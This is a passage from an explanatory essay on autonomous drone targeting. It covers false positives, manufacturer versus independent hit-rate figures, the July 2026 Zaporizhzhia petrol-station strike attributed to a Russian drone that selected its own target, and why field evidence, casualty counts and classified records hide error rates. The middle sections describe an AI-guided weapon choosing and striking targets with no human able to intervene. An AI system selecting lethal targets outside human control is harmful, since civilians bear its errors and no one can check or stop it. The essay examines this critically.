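Software that tracks a target chosen by a human operator doesn't need to identify the type of object it is following. It can lose the target in smoke or switch to a similar vehicle nearby, but it doesn't have to pick the target out from thousands of objects. A drone that selects its own targets has to classify every object in its path. Most of those objects are not targets, so even a low error rate can produce many false positives, and each may lead to an attack with no one to stop it.

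Most published figures concern following a target. Watling and Reynolds (2025), of the British research institute RUSI, estimated in *Tactical Developments During the Third Year of the Russo-Ukrainian War* that 60 to 80% of Ukraine's small piloted attack drones failed to reach their targets. This estimate is independent but covers piloted drones in general. The claim that software raised one brigade's hit rate from 20% to 80% comes from a manufacturer, as does the estimate that automatic targeting captures less than half of targets because of camouflage. No independent test of machine-vision guidance at the front seems to be public.

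Even if the manufacturer's 80% hit rate is accurate, it might not result from the software recognizing targets. Suppose that of 100 piloted drones, 20 hit, 60 lose their video link near the target and 20 fail for other reasons. If the software completes 50 of the 60 interrupted attacks, the hit rate rises from 20% to 70%. The software has only followed objects that people selected, and it would follow a school bus equally well if an operator marked one.

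Both countries are now testing drones that choose their own targets. Ukraine's former defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, has said that Ukrainian forces were testing them in Russian-occupied Crimea, and Meduza notes that nobody has reported deaths from those attacks. Whether a system chooses its own targets may soon matter in law as well. In November 2026, countries at a UN conference discussed whether to begin negotiations on a treaty about autonomous weapons. The UN definition covers a system that both selects and strikes a target, so it would exclude Maven, according to Bot Mutiny.

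### The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026, a Russian Molniya drone exploded near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed a 19-year-old student and two men aged 41 and 48. Ukrainian officials and drone experts told the New York Times that the drone had selected its final target without an operator. In The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026), Kateryna Bondar of CSIS calls it the first documented case of a Russian drone with an autonomous system killing civilians.

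Nobody outside Russia observed the drone's decision, so investigators inferred it from the flight and the wreckage. The drone flew in a group of about six, none of which transmitted radio signals. The drones had cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator. They carried Nvidia Jetson Orin modules, small computers that cost a few hundred dollars and can run vision software. Officials said the module was not encrypted and that experts had found on it terrain images and code showing which kinds of object the software had learned to recognise and attack.

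The missing antenna and the radio silence suggest that nobody was steering the drone by radio at the end. Some drones receive commands through a fibre-optic cable instead, but the published accounts mention neither a cable nor a spool. A drone without a link could also fly to a fixed point by matching the ground to stored images, so silence alone doesn't prove that it selected a target. The code is much better evidence. It shows the software's capabilities, but establishing what the software did on the fatal flight would require a log of its detections.

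The New York Times saw the modules in two other wrecks, and Nvidia confirmed from photographs that they were Jetson Orins. The newspaper did not show the wreck of the drone that killed the three people, and Ukraine has an interest in publicising such an attack. It is plausible that the drone was autonomous, and several details support this, but outsiders have not been able to check the most important one.

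According to the investigators, operators directed the drone to the petrol station, and the software then looked for something like a propane tank. The drone failed to fly around a nearby building and exploded before reaching its target. As far as has been reported, the error was in navigation or obstacle avoidance. The software may have recognised the tanks but the drone could not reach them, or it may not have seen them at all. A person had sent an armed drone to a civilian petrol station to blow up its gas, so better recognition would not have made the attack harmless.

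### Limits of evidence from the field

False positives sometimes leave bodies and witnesses, but misses usually leave no evidence. If a drone flies over a hidden missile launcher and reports an empty field, nobody knows there was an error unless the launcher turns up later, and even then few people would trace it back to that flight. Calculating a detection rate requires knowing about all the targets, including those the system missed, which is possible on a test range but almost never in a war. The public record therefore makes false positives look like the main problem, whether or not they are.

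Known false positives are not a fair sample either, because they come mostly from places that reporters can reach and from attacks with many victims. Evidence from wreckage is also biased. In Zaporizhzhia, some of the most informative drones were those that failed to explode, because drones that worked as intended destroyed much of the evidence about how they worked.

Counts of victims depend heavily on who counts them. The Pentagon found that its strikes in Yemen in 2025 had killed 153 civilians, while Airwars reported that at least 258 may have died, according to CBS News' *U.S. military operations killed 153 civilians last year, Pentagon says* (2026). The military made no site visits and interviewed no witnesses for its assessments, and it was still examining 15 other incidents. A difference this large could easily hide any effect of a software change.

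Secrecy makes it hard to connect a death with a particular system. The number of strikes that Maven's algorithms assisted in Iraq and Syria remains classified. Declassifying the records might not be enough. According to Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026), the US military told Airwars and The Independent that it has "no way of knowing" whether it used AI in specific strikes. If that is accurate, nobody, including the military, can calculate an error rate for those strikes.

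A wrong strike often has several causes, each of them necessary. At Minab, an up-to-date file, a link between two databases, or a review by someone who looked at a recent picture might have saved the school. In such a case, it is more useful to ask what would have happened if one step had gone differently than to ask what percentage of the blame belongs to AI, which has no good answer. But this approach requires a record of each step.

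After the Tempe crash, investigators could reconstruct the software's errors to a tenth of a second and publish them, because Uber's car had stored every label and predicted path. An equivalent record of a military strike would include the images, boxes, scores and threshold, what the operator saw, and how long the operator had to decide. No government appears to have published such a record for any strike described here.
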